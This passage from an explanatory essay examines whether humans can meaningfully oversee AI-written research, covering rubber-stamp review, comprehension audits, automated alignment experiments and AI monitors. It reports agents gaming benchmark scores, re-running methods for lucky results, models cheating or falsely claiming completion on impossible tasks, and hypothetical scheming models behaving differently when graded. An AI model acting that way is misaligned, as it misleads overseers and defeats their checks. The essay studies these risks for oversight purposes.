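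This result is weaker than it sounds because it compares people who felt accountable with people who didn't, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. In a fuller 1998 report on 25 pilots, Mosier and colleagues explained that telling pilots they would have to justify their performance made no significant difference. Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found a clearer effect in 2000: making participants accountable for their accuracy or overall performance reduced both kinds of error. What people are accountable for therefore seems to matter, and a laboratory that judges its researchers by how many experiments they finish gives them no extra reason to check.

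### A signature every 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, signed claim rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna's PxDx system compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that the company would pay for, and picked out the mismatches for the doctors to reject. Many states expect a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

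Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with the 25,000 hours it would have taken at five minutes per claim.

Cigna disputed the reporting. It said that the system sped up payment for routine claims and that nobody was refused care, because the reviews took place after treatment. The time per claim doesn't show how many rejections were wrong, and most may have been correct if the list of approved tests was sound. But a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't find the wrong ones, so although doctors signed every rejection, their review added almost nothing to the software's decision.

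When a reviewer at an AI laboratory approves a flawed experiment, there may be nobody who knows they have a reason to complain, whereas a patient whose claim is rejected knows about it and can appeal.

### Rules that make a weak safeguard look strong

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies and argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and overriding it only when it is wrong. Green also argues that, by promising a human safeguard, the policies make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and for the agency and its supplier to avoid responsibility for the results.

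Green would first require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all, and to support any proposed human oversight with evidence that it works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead. Green doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the human and let the algorithm decide.

Green's evidence comes from government decisions about individuals. It applies less directly to code review, because a researcher reviewing code usually knows far more about the system than a caseworker knows about a risk score. The argument about legitimacy applies more easily. A manager who would never let an agent change a safety evaluation unsupervised may let it do so because "a person approves every change", without asking whether that person can tell a good change from a bad one.

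When something goes wrong, the person who approved the work is the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over what happened.

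One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators took this to mean that it had closed. Their errors contributed to the accident, but they were relying on misleading information about a critical valve.

A researcher who approves an agent's work from the agent's own summary is in a similar position if the summary leaves out a failed test. Punishing that researcher would do little to prevent a repeat, because the next reviewer would get the same kind of summary. Blame is fairer if the researcher had the logs, enough time and the power to reject the work, but approved it without reading the logs.

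### Review in open-source AI projects

Outsiders can't watch reviewers inside the leading laboratories, but many AI projects develop their software in public. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 such projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes. They identified AI-written code by the traces that coding tools leave, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author. By the end, 17% of proposed changes had such traces. Many tools leave none, so the true share is higher.

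Most projects kept their formal review procedure, but reviewers wrote much less. Among changes without detected AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed close to 80%. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines on these changes had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 rate. For changes with detected AI use, the figure was 36% of that same early-2024 rate.

The changes had also become longer, which makes a difference to how bad this looks. Dividing the number of lines by the number of reviewed changes allows a comparison per change:

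| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with a human review | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Lines per reviewed change | about 370 | about 600 | about 770 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | about 1.4 | about 1.1 | about 1.1 |

Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each change, and they left about as many on AI-assisted changes as on others. One explanation is that people give each change roughly the same amount of attention, however long it is. If so, an agent that submits longer changes gets less scrutiny per line without anyone deciding to lower the standard.

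Review comments can also fall without any loss of attention. The line counts include software-generated files that nobody needs to read. An automated reviewer may have already dealt with the small mistakes that people used to comment on. The code may have improved, or colleagues may discuss it in a chat channel instead. A reviewer can also read every line and have nothing to say. However, Bodkin and colleagues cite a study of three large software projects in which participation in code review predicted fewer defects after release. That finding is a reason to investigate a fall in comments, but it doesn't show what caused the fall.

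The gap in review rates between AI-assisted and other changes is also less certain than it appears in the table. It disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of merged changes. The fall in comments is more robust, since it also appears among the 332 projects that were active throughout.

The study treated 42 very busy accounts separately. Each had merged at least 300 changes in a quarter, usually with some kind of automation, though not necessarily AI. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In projects active throughout, people still reviewed 44% in June, so much of the drop came from projects that joined the sample later. New projects may be starting out with less review than established ones ever had.

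People may review a laboratory's private code more closely than this because errors in it do the company more harm, or less closely because its agents are better and its staff busier. The laboratories could settle the question with data they already have, such as how long people spend inspecting an agent's output and how often they question it. None has published such figures so far.

### What researchers say about reading the code

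Without figures, researchers' own accounts are the main evidence from inside the laboratories. Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code, was an early developer of Lean and has worked at the company for almost five years. His *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) warns that researchers are losing both "the ability and the will" to treat research done by models as their own. The loss of will matters because training can restore an ability but does not help someone who could read the code and no longer sees the point.

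Selsam wrote the statement as a warning about AI risk, and he describes his colleagues without giving numbers. But he doesn't exaggerate what the models can do. He says AI has greatly sped up coding, but other things still limit the pace of research, including the interpretation of ambiguous experiments.

Bodkin and colleagues also quote posts by an OpenAI researcher who uses the pseudonym roon. According to roon, staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the Astra model to read what another has produced. People were still reading the code only a model generation or so earlier.

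The statements from Anthropic are often cited alongside these, but they don't show that anyone stopped reading the work. One employee told Anthropic that it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself", but that person may still have read all the code. Another felt superfluous on days when everything worked, but on days when everything broke, didn't understand why and realised "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This employee had lost understanding of the work and noticed only when something went wrong. When everything works, researchers will approve the work whether or not they understand it.

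A handful of remarks can't show how common any of this is. Worried people may be more likely to speak up, and Anthropic chose which of its employees to quote. But the speakers have no obvious reason to make themselves look careless, and their remarks establish that some researchers at a leading laboratory direct work they don't read.

### What the rules demand

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed on several limits for AI. One ruled out systems that can replicate themselves or make themselves more capable unless people explicitly approve and take part. The statement has no legal force, and a laboratory could comply with its literal wording by having someone click "approve" and start the training run. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means nothing unless the person understands what they approve, so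 a laboratory that wants to honour the statement has to maintain that understanding.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. It doesn't specify how much overseers have to understand or how to test their understanding.

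The Act, as adopted in 2024, scheduled Article 14 to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Whichever date applies, the article hardly affects a laboratory's internal research. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, but not writing training code. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. A coding agent that the company already sells would fall outside that exemption, but using it to write research code still wouldn't make it high-risk. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't have to show that their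 staff understand the research behind the model.

Voluntary standards leave the same gap. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Its auditors check whether a company has management processes, not whether its researchers understand their work. American bank regulators have some of the most mature rules for checking the models that companies rely on, but their 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because these are new and changing quickly.

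### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly, in an examination similar to the oral defence of a doctoral thesis. They build on a proposal by Fangzhou Lin and colleagues that people who oversee AI should have to meet a minimum level of understanding, and add a procedure with consequences. A comprehension audit would run as follows:

1. **Selection.** Auditors, preferably from outside the company, follow the laboratory's work over several months. They choose a contribution, such as a change to the training method or a finished experiment and its conclusions. They pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team that produces more code while its reviewers write less.
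2. **Preparation.** The auditors study the code, logs and records of decisions without telling the team. They may use AI to find their way around, but they have to learn the material well enough to run the examination themselves.
3. **Short notice.** The team learns of the audit only when the auditors schedule the meeting, which takes place too soon for anyone to make up for what they don't know. If the team lets the deadline pass, the work goes on hold.
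4. **Oral questions.** For up to about 90 minutes, the people responsible explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use software to display the code but not to analyse it or to answer for them. They also have to say if they learned something only after the work was finished.
5. **Grade.** The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For each important aspect, at least one person present has to understand it.
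6. **Consequences.** After a failure, the laboratory pauses the release of any system that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. Repeated failures can cost a whole unit its authority to release anything. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force in the meantime.

The people who directed the work and accepted the results have to answer for all of it, however much of it AI did. They need to understand the design, the code and the process thoroughly, and know the findings well. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can fully do that. If the expert on an important system leaves, colleagues who keep developing it would get about two months to learn it.

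An invented example, drafted by Claude Fable and edited by Bodkin and colleagues, shows what the questions are meant to find. A team of five has agents write most of a program that tries out training settings, scores each run and automatically passes the best model to other teams. People reviewed every change, and all the tests passed. In the meeting, the team leader describes the design well and says runs that stop early are left out of the ranking. An auditor asks to see where the code does this. The code instead fills in an unfinished run's missing scores with the median of the finished runs, so a model could win on tests it never took. Nobody in the room knows whether that has happened. The team fails, and the program may not pass on any more models until the team has answered that question and fixed the scoring.

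In a second invented case, an engineer gets an odd benchmark result, runs the test again and reports only the second result. The engineer can list possible causes of the odd result and admits having no good reason to discard the first run. The team passes with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the engineer judged poorly but knew what had happened.

This keeps the audit focused on understanding and gives people less reason to hide their mistakes. It also means a team can pass with a wrong result. The audit covers part of epistemic access, one of the four conditions for effective oversight. A laboratory would still need planted errors to learn whether its researchers notice flaws, and records of decisions to learn whether their objections have any effect.

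### Why 22 audits might be enough

Auditors can discover that understanding has become poor across a laboratory by examining a random sample of contributions. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For example, if one contribution in ten would fail, 22 audits have a just over 90% chance of finding a failure, because the chance that all 22 pass is 0.9²², or just under 10%.

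| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers hold only if auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognised only half, the chance of catching at least one in 22 audits would fall from 90% to 68%. The numbers also depend on failures being spread independently over the contributions, but one overworked team might account for most of them.

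A single failure is weak evidence of how common the problem is. If one of 22 audits fails, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 23% (a 95% confidence interval). If one contribution in 100 would fail an audit, 22 random audits would have just a 20% chance of finding one. Auditors, like code reviewers, therefore also have to choose some of their targets by risk.

### Objections to the audits

A pilot would take a modest amount of a laboratory's time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 audits would require about 150 hours from its staff, mostly for four people to attend each meeting, plus the work of giving the auditors access. The auditors would need about 1,000 hours, or 45 per audit. They may be harder to find than to pay, because they need to know as much as the people they examine, and most people who do already work at a laboratory. A failure would burden the laboratory more than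 the audits do, because it would have to delay a release.

Teams could also cram before an audit. The short notice limits this, and auditors can depart from their planned questions when an answer sounds rehearsed. They also look for documents from the time of the decision, since someone who learned the material the night before the audit did not understand it when they approved it. One purpose of audits is to make people study their agents' work as they go along. The accountability experiments give some reason to expect this effect if researchers feel answerable for their understanding and don't just know that an audit exists.

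The independence of auditors is a more serious difficulty. An auditor whose income or access depends on a laboratory has a reason not to fail it, and there are few laboratories to hire auditors. Proposed remedies are to rotate auditors and have an outside body oversee them. The strongest proposal would also make audits compulsory and stop laboratories from choosing their auditors. That would need a law, and without one, auditors would depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine.

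Competition discourages the audits for the same reason it discourages days without AI. A laboratory that pauses a release over a failed audit may fall behind one that holds no audits. Bodkin and colleagues reply that laboratories also have reasons to want to understand their own systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has called for the government to require this. Neither promise includes testing what staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues accept that rules that bind all competitors would be the strongest protection.

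The audits could also create moral crumple zones if a failure were held against the researchers who happened to be present. Under the proposal, a failure can't lead to discipline or a worse performance review, and an executive has to fix the problem. These rules protect people formally, but colleagues will still criticize a team whose failure delays a launch.

Some researchers don't think people need to understand the work. If AI reviewers became good enough, laboratories could rely on them, much as programmers rely on compilers. The evidence doesn't yet support relying on them. Ding and colleagues found nine automated research systems that ran the whole cycle from idea to result on their own. Only one had a built-in check that outsiders had validated, and that system predates language-model agents. Bodkin and colleagues would let laboratories drop human oversight once someone makes a strong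 case that doing so is safe.

No laboratory had piloted comprehension audits when Bodkin and colleagues proposed them in October 2026. Their suggested pilot would last three months and carry no binding consequences. Two auditors would grade each team separately, and the grading would count as reliable if they agreed at least 90% of the time. If the auditors found no gaps, the staff might understand their work well or the questions might be too easy, and the pilot would not show which. A laboratory could find out by also examining a few researchers who had read only an agent's summary of the work, since they should fail a good test.

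## Why alignment research is harder to check

A team can understand every line of an experiment and still be wrong about what the result means. Alignment researchers run this risk more than most because much of their work ends in a judgment that nobody can score. If an agent trains a model to stop agreeing with users' false beliefs, a researcher can count how often the model agrees before and after the training, but has no comparable count for deciding whether 40 such experiments show that the model is safe to release.

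### Tasks with and without a score

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Experts agree on the right answer to a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, but may reasonably disagree about a fuzzy one, such as judging what a paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what makes a photograph show a bus, but nearly everyone can tell whether it does. Tasks are hard to supervise when people lack clear criteria and their judgment is also systematically flawed. Physicists in the 19th century, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, despite having little evidence for it.

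Alignment research depends on at least two tasks that are hard to supervise. Researchers have to judge what a test reveals about a model's behaviour outside the test, and combine many uncertain findings into one verdict. Researchers who make models more capable can check their work more easily, because they can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. The equivalent for alignment would be to give a model real power to do harm and see whether it misbehaves. Alignment researchers can't do that safely, so they rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity.

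When a proxy supplies a score, agents can already do a lot of the work. Anthropic published two experiments on this in 2026.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A small model acts as the teacher and labels training examples, some of them incorrectly. A larger model learns from those labels. If it only copies the teacher, it ends up no better, but it may instead learn the task the labels were meant to teach and outperform the teacher.

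The researchers measured success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the larger student model would score 80% if it learned from correct labels. If the student scores 75% after learning from the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap.

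The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. Their best result recovered 0.97 of the gap. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

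The agents had far more working time than the two researchers, who would have worked about 110 hours if they worked eight hours a day. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, which gave them more chances of a lucky result. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that agents can easily try many approaches than that they have better ideas.

The agents' methods did not always work in new settings. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task. The second recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also took one idea that had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original setting and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. They gained half a point, which could easily be noise. They tested only that one idea, and they suspect that they did not draw out the larger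 model's own judgments well enough. But they found that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given.

Some agents improved their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually right and had the student choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. In the coding task, agents ran the programs when the student was supposed to predict whether they worked. Wen and colleagues disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The researchers could tell whether a score of 0.97 was real only because they had also examined the methods.

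People also contributed more than the headline result suggests. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. The researchers also gave each agent a different, vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human result instead of four times. But the agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a detailed workflow.

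The researchers checked the agents' ideas in much less time than they would have needed to come up with them, but that may not last. Wen and colleagues expect agents that optimise only for results to produce ideas that are hard to verify, and Anthropic warns of an "alien science" that people could no longer interpret.

### Ten known failures

In August, agents worked on failures that models actually show, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's full report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes the procedure for each failure:

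1. Four agents survey the published research.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel. Each proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor reads the code. It rejects a method that uses benchmark data, learns from a stronger model's answers or differs from its description.
4. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
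5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and disqualifies the method if the model has clearly become less capable.
6. The agents see one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

Each benchmark score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes. The program combines these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. This makes it harder to succeed by exploiting one badly designed test.

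The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also reduced each failure on a benchmark the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In most cases they helped in Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke another into misbehaving. Methods the agents developed against a single benchmark did not carry over in this way, so it mattered that people had chosen a variety of benchmarks.

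For deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%. But the human figure is an average over six researchers, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents had roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is likely to be too high. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that agents search for promising methods and people then refine them, since agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid the researchers.

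The check on capability was weak. The winning methods lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The test had only 200 prompts, so each drop fell within the margin of error and the methods passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that the models are as capable as before.

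After the runs, another monitor checked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had re-run the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None became a winning method. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because such plans still tend to appear in the model's written reasoning, but says this might not be true of future models.

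In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to help align a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples, and the model trained on them scored 65% in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit. Chen and colleagues point out that they treated and measured only ten failures, so the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

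People still decided what counted as success, and they read roughly 25 test questions and 25 model answers from each benchmark before accepting it. Agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a benchmark for it.

### How errors could get past reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute ask what would happen if agents took on the rest of the work. They imagine a series of models in which each generation helps to assess the next. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the new model is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden aim. If the estimated risk is low enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor.

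Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents automating alignment research are honest, everyone involved could sincerely believe that a dangerous model was safe. They set aside the possibility that agents sabotage the research, and the possibility that it fails to find a way of aligning the next model, in which case people would at least know that they had failed.

Their first claim is that a safety assessment can't avoid hard-to-supervise tasks. Even work that looks clear-cut involves many small judgments. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a realistic situation and what to make of an ambiguous response. Errors in these judgments will get past reviewers whether a person or an agent made them. Their second claim is that agents' errors will be harder to find than people's, for several reasons.

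One reason is that developers train models partly on human approval, which discourages the errors that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in a large project, and reviewers can see half of them. Further training removes 45 of the visible errors and none of the others. The agent now makes only 55 errors, but reviewers can find just 5 of them. Their detection rate has fallen from 50% to 9%, although they are as skilled and careful as before.

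Agents also make mistakes that a human colleague wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses a test file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Anyone could correct this in seconds, but a reviewer used to human work might never think to check the file name.

People may also be unable to evaluate some arguments. An agent might justify a safety claim with concepts that people don't have, or with patterns it learned from more data than anyone could read. This reason is the most speculative, since people could still follow the agents' ideas in both of Anthropic's experiments. If they no longer could, they couldn't rely on a proof checker to verify a safety claim, as they can with a theorem.

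The remaining reasons are the sheer volume of research that agents can produce and the tendency of similar agents to make the same mistakes.

In most sciences, later work exposes earlier errors. Physicists eventually gave up the aether after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Researchers correct errors less well in fields whose claims are harder to test, such as psychology. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not be able to correct their errors in time, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake. They conclude that agents have to perform hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time.

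Nobody yet knows how to train agents to do that. Developers could train them on related tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but to find out whether it had, they would need to be able to judge the harder task. Developers could also use scalable oversight, a family of methods in which AI helps people evaluate AI, for example by splitting a hard question into easier ones. But some of the smaller questions will still call for judgment, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Existing methods also have no good way to combine answers whose uncertainties are related.

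This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and some of its steps are better supported than others. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. These figures show that models produce misleading work under pressure, but testers caught the behaviour, so the figures don't show how much goes unnoticed. The claim about later correction is also disputable, since OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. Their case depends on whether people will still be able to catch it easily in models that exceed human ability, before a mistake becomes too difficult to undo.

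### Five checkers with the same blind spot

Having several reviewers check the same work is a common safeguard, but it is undermined when the reviewers make similar mistakes. Suppose that five AI checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given error is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Suppose instead that half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all five share. They all miss the 10% of errors in the blind spot. Each also independently misses one in nine of the remaining errors, which accounts for the other half of its misses. With *n* checkers, the share of errors that all of them miss is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^*n*.

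| Checkers | Errors all of them miss, if misses are independent | Errors all of them miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Suppose five checkers each miss 20% of the errors in a body of work that contains 10,000. Together they would miss about three errors if they were independent, but about 1,000 if they were similar. A laboratory that knew only the 20% figure could not tell which situation it was in. Adding more similar checkers wouldn't help, because the share of errors that they all miss can't fall below 10%.

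A different kind of checker can help even if it is less accurate. A human expert who misses half of all errors is much worse than any of the five agents, but if the expert's misses are unrelated to the agents' shared blind spot, adding the expert halves the remaining errors from 10% to 5%. For the same reason, a forecaster who is less accurate than a computer can improve a combined forecast. The expert helps less if training has taught the agents to avoid only the errors that people can see, because the expert would then miss the remaining errors too.

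Copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers learned in training), and models from the same company tend to learn from similar data and reward signals. Human reviewers share biases too, and a whole field can share an assumption. In the August experiment, the agents and the monitors that checked them ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. This makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated checkers would be, though it doesn't show that the monitors missed anything.

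Findings can be correlated even when each is correct given its assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how such models behave. As an invented example, suppose researchers start with a 10% estimate of the risk that the model is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.01%. But suppose there remains a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that the papers provide no evidence if it is. The risk is then about 2%, nearly 200 times higher, although none of the papers contains a mistake that a reviewer could find.

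A laboratory could try to avoid the problem by basing its assessment on a few key papers. But if an agent selects them, the assessment depends on the agent's judgment about which evidence matters, and that judgment is also hard to supervise.

### The case for automating alignment research anyway

People who want to automate alignment research know about many of these difficulties but think the alternative is worse. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, April 2025) describes two feedback loops. In one, AI helps make AI more capable, and in the other it helps make AI safer. If the first speeds up while the second still depends on a small number of people, those people will probably run out of time unless companies slow down.

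Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. People can judge some work just by whether a number goes up. Most science also requires them to interpret experiments, which they have a good record of doing because new data or mathematics can settle many disputes. Conceptual research, like philosophy, depends mainly on thinking, and experts in it make slower progress and agree less. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in the second group, so he is fairly optimistic that people can evaluate it.

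His main reply to the problem of hard-to-supervise tasks is that agents can run experiments that improve evaluation. For example, suppose people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third. They can train a model on the first level and test whether its skill carries over to the second, which gives some evidence about the third. Agents could run thousands of such studies and also test tools for reading a model's internal activity or detecting deception. The better tools would then help people evaluate the conceptual work.

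The physics test fails if a model deliberately behaves differently when it knows that people can grade it. Carlsmith therefore treats detecting scheming as especially important. He compares the problem to a manager reviewing an employee's code. The review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that the employee hid on purpose. It may be enough if the manager also has good evidence that the employee isn't trying to hide anything. People usually have such evidence about the motives of human colleagues, but it is harder to get for an AI model.

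Carlsmith also expects commercial incentives to help. Companies want to automate other work that is hard to evaluate, such as biology research, and will pay for ways to evaluate it. But those methods may come too late, and mistakes in other work are usually less serious. A company that wastes money on a failed training run can try again, but it may not be able to after a mistaken safety assessment.

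Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest about how well people can judge research that lacks a score. Both want experiments on evaluation itself. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving beginners various kinds of AI help on tasks that an expert can judge but a beginner can't, then measuring how close the beginners come to the expert's answer. It isn't yet known whether a method that lifts a beginner to an expert's level would also help an expert judge something that no person can judge unaided.

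### Handing over

OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in 2023. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that the leaders of its Superalignment team, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". They reasoned that existing methods would stop working because people would be unable to supervise AI much smarter than themselves, and that an AI researcher could help find new ones. The team has since broken up, but the same reasoning applies to the automated AI researcher that OpenAI now aims to build by 2028. A system that can form hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results could study both alignment and capabilities. How well it studied alignment would depend on whether skills learned on tasks with clear scores carried over to tasks without them.

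Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks people don't have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. That model could then work on aligning more powerful successors. It wouldn't have to be perfect, because human researchers also make mistakes. If its mistakes were fewer and less harmful than theirs, keeping people in charge of the work would make the outcome worse.

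It is hard to tell when a model is ready to do alignment research. Transformer asked alignment researchers whether they had a benchmark or checklist for deciding this, and they said no. They also knew of no agreement on what would be good enough. Carlsmith acknowledges another problem. AI that is capable enough to help substantially with safety may also be capable enough to do great harm, so people would need to align it fairly well before using it to work on alignment.

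People can delegate alignment research to AI and still oversee it. Carlsmith uses "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product") for AI that can safely do alignment research at the level of top human experts. People could supervise such a system, for example by reviewing its work as it appears and stepping in when they find a problem. He reserves "hand-off" for the point where people no longer contribute meaningfully to the quality or safety of the research. A laboratory could build an alignment MVP and decide against a hand-off, though supervision would slow the research, and a competitor might not accept that delay.

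*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at ICML 2026 (a major machine-learning conference), disputes the idea that alignment research is limited by how capable the models are. On this view, which the paper calls the "big" version of the case for automation, alignment research will speed up as more capable models make the risks grow. Some forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that structural barriers are the main limit, and that progress depends on building up institutions that can use automated research.

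Anthropic's April experiment offers some support for this view. Wen and colleagues found that the agents had plenty of ideas, but that measures of success the agents couldn't game were scarce. More capable agents might help design better measures, but they would not by themselves give a laboratory independent auditors or an agreed standard for release. Human limits also matter. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, including limited attention and the difficulty of verifying work beyond one's expertise. Both problems get worse as agents produce more research and the research gets harder.

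Capability still matters, because a model that couldn't run an experiment would be no use to even the best-organised laboratory. But if the position paper is right, a company that plans to leave most alignment work until its models are better should be building the institutions now.

### AI that oversees AI

People already use AI for much of the oversight. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes that read a model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer, agents that investigate suspicious cases, and finally human response.

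AI also tests safeguards. Anthropic used to rely heavily on a "bug bounty", which pays outsiders for finding ways to make its models give dangerous help. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had met its goal of building an internal method that finds at least as much as all the bounty's participants combined. This improves safety because an automated system can keep testing every day.

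A laboratory's reasons for trusting its agents are circular. It trusts them partly because a monitor has found no problem, and it trusts the monitor because the monitor has done well in tests. But agents increasingly write the code for those tests and help interpret the results. If all of these systems are built from similar models, one blind spot could affect every step. A programmer can test a suspect compiler against an unrelated one, but AI laboratories have no equally exact comparison.

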